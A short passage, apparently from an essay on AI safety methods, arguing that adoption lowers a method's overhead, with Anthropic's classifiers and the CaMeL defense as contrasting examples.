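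Adoption can also reduce a method's overhead. Anthropic had a strong reason to make its classifiers more efficient once it had committed to running them on its products, and within about a year it had cut their overhead from 23.7% to about 1%. A researcher who compared methods only in 2026 would find an efficient classifier in wide use and might conclude that it spread because it was efficient. CaMeL has had no comparable investment from a company that has to run it every day, so its present overhead may be a poor guide to its overhead if a large developer adopted it.
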